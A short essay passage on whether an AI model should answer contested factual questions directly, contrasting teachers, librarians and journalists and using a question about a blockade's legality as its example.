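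Teachers want students to manage without them eventually. A teacher might have a student compare two accounts of a war before explaining either. Feng and colleagues found that some early ChatGPT users had it write large parts of their papers, and most teachers would object to that even if every sentence were true. But teachers know their students and have authority over what they study. An adult who wants the terms of a ceasefire before a meeting hasn't asked for a lesson, and withholding the answer for their own good would be the paternalism Bunge rejects.

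Suppose the person who asked about the blockade says, "Just tell me if it's legal." A teacher might hold back the answer, and a librarian would offer the documents. If most of the lawyers who have studied the blockade consider it illegal, the assistant should say so, as a good journalist would, and include the court's key sentence and the government's reply. It should also answer without asking which side the person is on, as a good librarian would.
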